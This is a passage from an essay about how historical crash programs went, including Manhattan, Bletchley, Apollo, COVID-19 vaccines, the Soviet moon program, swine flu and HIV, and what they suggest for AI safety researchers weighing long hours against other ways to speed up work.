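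By 2024 the website Retraction Watch had counted more than 400 COVID-19 papers that journals had retracted or authors had withdrawn, out of around 400,000 published on the disease. That is about one in a thousand, which isn't clearly worse than the rate in other recent research. Readers also checked COVID-19 papers unusually closely, and many bad papers remain in print, so the small trials are better evidence that haste wasted effort.

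### Hours, months and years

In a comment on Salamon's essay about emergencies, AI safety researcher Nora Ammann drew on COVID-19 projects in which people sprinted for one to three months. She wrote that these sprints make different demands from emergencies that last hours or years.

This adds a middle case to Salamon's rule that life should look more normal the longer an emergency lasts. Someone modeling an epidemic for two months has to eat and sleep properly, keep their temper with tired colleagues, and hand over work cleanly when they stop for the night. They can still put off a vacation, a hobby and most of their social life, but after five years of doing that they may have little social life to return to.

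A sprint of one to three months also fits the evidence from building sites, where crews on a 60-hour schedule were still ahead after ten weeks. People working on Apollo were asked to keep up something similar for years. Eli Tyre's yearly rehearsals for the final period before AGI would last only a week or a month, so they might teach people how to choose tasks under pressure but not show them how they will feel in the third month of a sprint.

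### Crash programs that failed

Los Alamos and Apollo are famous because they succeeded. The Soviet Union also tried to land someone on the moon, and approved its program in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech. Rival designers competed for a smaller budget than Apollo's. To save time and money, engineers never test-fired the N1 rocket's complete 30-engine first stage on the ground. They launched the rocket four times between 1969 and 1972. It failed every time, once destroying its launch pad, and the government abandoned it.

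Soviet engineers had the same goal as NASA and at least as much reason to hurry. Nothing suggests that they lost because they worked too few hours.

A program can also meet its deadline and turn out to be a mistake. In February 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The US government developed a vaccine and gave it to more than 40 million people that year. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the program in December after some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

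Preparing for a pandemic was reasonable, since many people could have died if officials had waited for proof. But officials committed early to vaccinating everyone, when they could have made and stored the vaccine while waiting to see whether the virus spread. AI safety researchers who permanently give something up because of a forecast face a similar choice, and they too should look for a version of the plan that they can still stop.

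Sometimes nobody knows how to reach the goal. In 1984 US health secretary Margaret Heckler hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later there was still no effective HIV vaccine, despite far more work than went into the first COVID-19 vaccines. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's cells, and researchers had no earlier success to build on.

### What the programs had in common

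| Program | Defined target | Known end date | Added people and money | Individual hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working bomb | No | About 130,000 people | 48 a week officially, often much longer in research |
| Bletchley Park | Readable enemy messages | No, but codes changed constantly | Staff grew about 75-fold | 48 a week, in rotating shifts |
| Apollo | A landing and safe return | End of 1969 | About 400,000 people | Six- and seven-day weeks at the launch site |
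| COVID-19 vaccines | Protection shown in a large trial | No | Billions of dollars | Long for many, but uncounted |
| Soviet moon program | A landing | Before the Americans | Less than Apollo, and divided | Unclear |
| AI safety | Only for some tasks | No | Growing, but more slowly | From about 40 to 80 or more |

The four successes all had a clear target and a large increase in staff or funding. Only Apollo had a fixed end date, so one doesn't seem necessary. Hours varied, and Bletchley succeeded with a 48-hour week. Four famous cases can't prove what makes a program succeed, and the Soviet program shows that a clear target isn't enough.

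Some AI safety work, such as testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, has a defined target, but alignment as a whole does not. The field has many forecasts of when AGI will arrive but no end date.

AI safety is gaining people and money, but more slowly than wartime programs did. At the growth rates Forethought estimates, the effective altruism community doubles every three to seven years, while Los Alamos doubled every nine months. The field can't match that pace just by hiring everyone who applies, because newcomers need mentors. The software engineer Fred Brooks warned in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, since the people who understand the work have to stop and teach. AI agents could add labor much faster, but people still have to check their work.

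Of these four measures, working long hours is the only one a researcher can take without anyone's permission, which may be partly why people in AI safety argue about it so much. Funders and lab directors have more choices. They could pay for several approaches in parallel, as the Manhattan Project did, or hire assistants for researchers who are doing clerical work late at night. They could also ask teams running small, incompatible studies of the same question to agree on one design and combine their results, as the hospitals in RECOVERY did.
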